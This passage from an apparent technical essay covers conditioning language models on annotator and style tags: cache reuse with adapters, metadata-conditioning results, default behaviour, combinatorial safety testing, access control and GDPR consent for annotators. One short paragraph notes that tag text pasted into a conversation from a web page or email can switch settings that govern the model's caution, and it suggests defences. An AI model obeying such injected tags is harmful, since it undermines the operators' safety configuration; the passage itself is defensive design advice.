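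Adapters interfere with caching more seriously, because they usually alter the matrices that produce the KV cache. The same system message therefore has different cached keys and values under each adapter. By default, vLLM keeps a separate cache for each adapter, according to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025).

Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tried reusing the main model's cache anyway. With about 8,000 tokens of context, this cut the time a small Qwen3 model with an adapter took to produce its first token from 486 milliseconds to 30, not counting the 417 milliseconds needed to build the cache once. Reuse seemed to reduce quality, as accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 4.6 points for one adapter and by 0.8 for another trained from a different random start, though the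 second drop could be chance. Question answering over long contexts also got worse.

*Activated LoRA* (2025) offers a cleaner solution. Its adapter takes effect only after a marker near the end of the prompt, so all adapters can share the same cache for the text before the marker. Developers have to train adapters this way, so the method can't speed up existing ones.

### When nobody sets the tag

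Many requests will arrive without a tag, and a model that always had one in training can do badly without it. To measure this, Gao and colleagues pretrained 1.6-billion-parameter models on web pages, with each page's web address in front of the text as a tag. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks with no tag in the prompt.

| Pretraining data | Average score without a tag |
|---|---|
| No tags | 55.7 |
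| Tags on everything | 50.3 |
| Tags on 90% of pages throughout | 56.4 |
| Tags for the first 90% of training, none for the last 10% | 56.7 |

Always using tags lowered performance by 5.4 points. Leaving them off a tenth of the data eliminated this drop, whether the untagged pages were spread throughout training or saved for the end. The researchers call the second approach MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown. It scored 0.3 points higher than spreading the untagged pages throughout, but that difference is small and the researchers trained each model only once.

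The tags still worked after the untagged phase. With the address of a trivia site in the prompt, the MeCo model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 54.7% without an address. Replacing each address with a random string during training also gave an average of 56.7, so even meaningless tags, like annotator IDs, can help a model learn.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports less favourable results from models trained on artificial languages with hidden topics. Models trained with tags were worse than those trained without them at inferring the topic from a short prompt, but about as good with a longer one. This is probably because they could read the topic from the tag during training and didn't have to learn to infer it from the text. Gao and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt for their main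 comparison, so they may have missed this weakness. Chat users often send a single short question, so developers should test prompts of that kind without tags. Both studies concern pretraining, and the best share of untagged examples may differ for SFT.

The choice of which tags to drop also determines how the model behaves by default, when a prompt has no tag. If a developer drops tags at random from the cautious and forthcoming annotators' answers, the untagged examples have the same mix of answers as the full pool, and the model refuses the borderline medical question half the time by default. If the developer drops tags only from the cautious annotator's answers, the model refuses 90% of the time by default. Qwen3's developers used this second approach to make reasoning the default.

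A developer who runs the service can instead have software insert a default tag whenever a request has none. The model then never receives an untagged prompt, and the developer can change the default without retraining. But if the developer publishes the weights, other people may run the model without that software and give it untagged prompts.

### Testing every setting and controlling access

A test of the default setting is weak evidence of how the model behaves under other settings. The MeCo model's accuracy on common-sense questions was 7.3 points lower when it was conditioned on the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, than on the trivia site's address. A style tag can also affect correctness or safety if the training answers in that style were worse, or if the style was common in one subject.

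Thorough testing becomes expensive quickly. If a model fails on 1% of harmful requests, the chance that it passes 300 independent ones without a failure is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A test of 300 answers with no failures is reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Repeating the test for all 125 combinations of three attributes takes 37,500 answers. If every combination failed 1% of the time, about six would still pass.

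With 25 combinations, a developer can test every pair of levels from any two attributes exactly once. The developer numbers the levels from 0 to 4, uses all 25 combinations of the first two attributes, and sets the third to the remainder when their sum is divided by 5. This takes 7,500 answers and can reveal a problem caused by two settings together, but may miss one that requires three. The developer should also test missing tags, impossible values such as "verbosity:7" and the combinations that users choose most often, and repeat all of these tests after each retraining.

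Permission to change a setting should depend on what the setting affects. Users can safely control length and most aspects of tone. Settings that affect the model's caution need more protection, such as the provider review that Zhang and colleagues proposed for safety configurations.

If a tag is ordinary text, a user can type it, and a web page or email pasted into the conversation can contain it. The developer can remove such text from user messages or use special tokens that typed text never produces. Neither measure stops a user from asking for the same behaviour in plain words, so the developer has to test those requests too.

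### Consent and data protection

Conditioning on annotator IDs also creates obligations to the annotators. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replacing a name with a code doesn't make data anonymous for an organisation that can link the code to the person. A developer who deletes the list of names may still hold identifiable text, because style can reveal an author. A classifier usually recognised the four VariErr annotators from groups of 20 explanations. Recognising someone in a large workforce would be much harder, but a colleague who knows their writing might be able to.

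A model of a person raises further concerns because it can produce text that the person never wrote. An adapter trained on the nurse's answers could give dangerous medical advice in her style, and people who recognised it might attribute the advice to her. A head trained to predict someone's hate speech labels may also indicate their political views, which are a specially protected category of data under the GDPR.

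A developer should ask annotators separately for permission to imitate their style, because agreeing to write demonstrations doesn't imply agreeing to that, and should explain who will be able to select the style. Annotators should be able to refuse without losing work, or their consent means little. They should also know what will happen if they leave or change their minds.

That promise is easiest to keep with separate adapters. If the main model never trained on an annotator's answers, deleting their adapter removes their influence. If the annotator instead has an ID token in a shared model, deleting the token only removes the means of selecting that annotator, and the other weights keep whatever they learned from the answers.

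A developer who doesn't need to model individual annotators can group them and discard the link to each person before training. Tags for length or formality describe the answer itself, so the developer doesn't need any record of who wrote it.

### If most people keep the default

One objection is that all this work serves very few people. Users often leave settings alone, and someone who wants a shorter answer can ask for one. If conditioning also makes the default slightly worse, everyone else pays for it. Let u be the share of conversations that use another setting, g the average gain in those conversations and d the average loss in the rest. Conditioning does more good than harm, before counting its cost, only if

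u × g > (1 − u) × d

If u is 5%, the gain has to be at least 19 times the loss to offset it. Qwen split its models because it was concerned about quality. Even a smaller loss than the one it feared could outweigh the benefit of a setting that hardly anyone uses.

The argument is strong for personal style settings but weaker elsewhere. A hospital, for example, may choose a setting once for thousands of patients who never see it. Counting the people who change a setting would miss nearly all of the benefit to those patients, so the developer should count conversations instead.

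A tag can also improve the default, as quality scores did for models trained on volunteers' answers. MeCo's one-point gain over ordinary pretraining came without any tag in the prompt. In these cases d is negative, so conditioning is worthwhile even if u is zero.

A developer can estimate u before building anything by counting how often users of the pooled model ask for shorter, simpler or more formal answers. Counting similar requests in operators' system messages gives the same information about settings for whole products. These counts miss people who would use a setting but never think to ask, and include some people for whom a plain request already works. A trial of a visible control that at first just adds a hidden instruction would show how many people change the setting and whether they keep the change.
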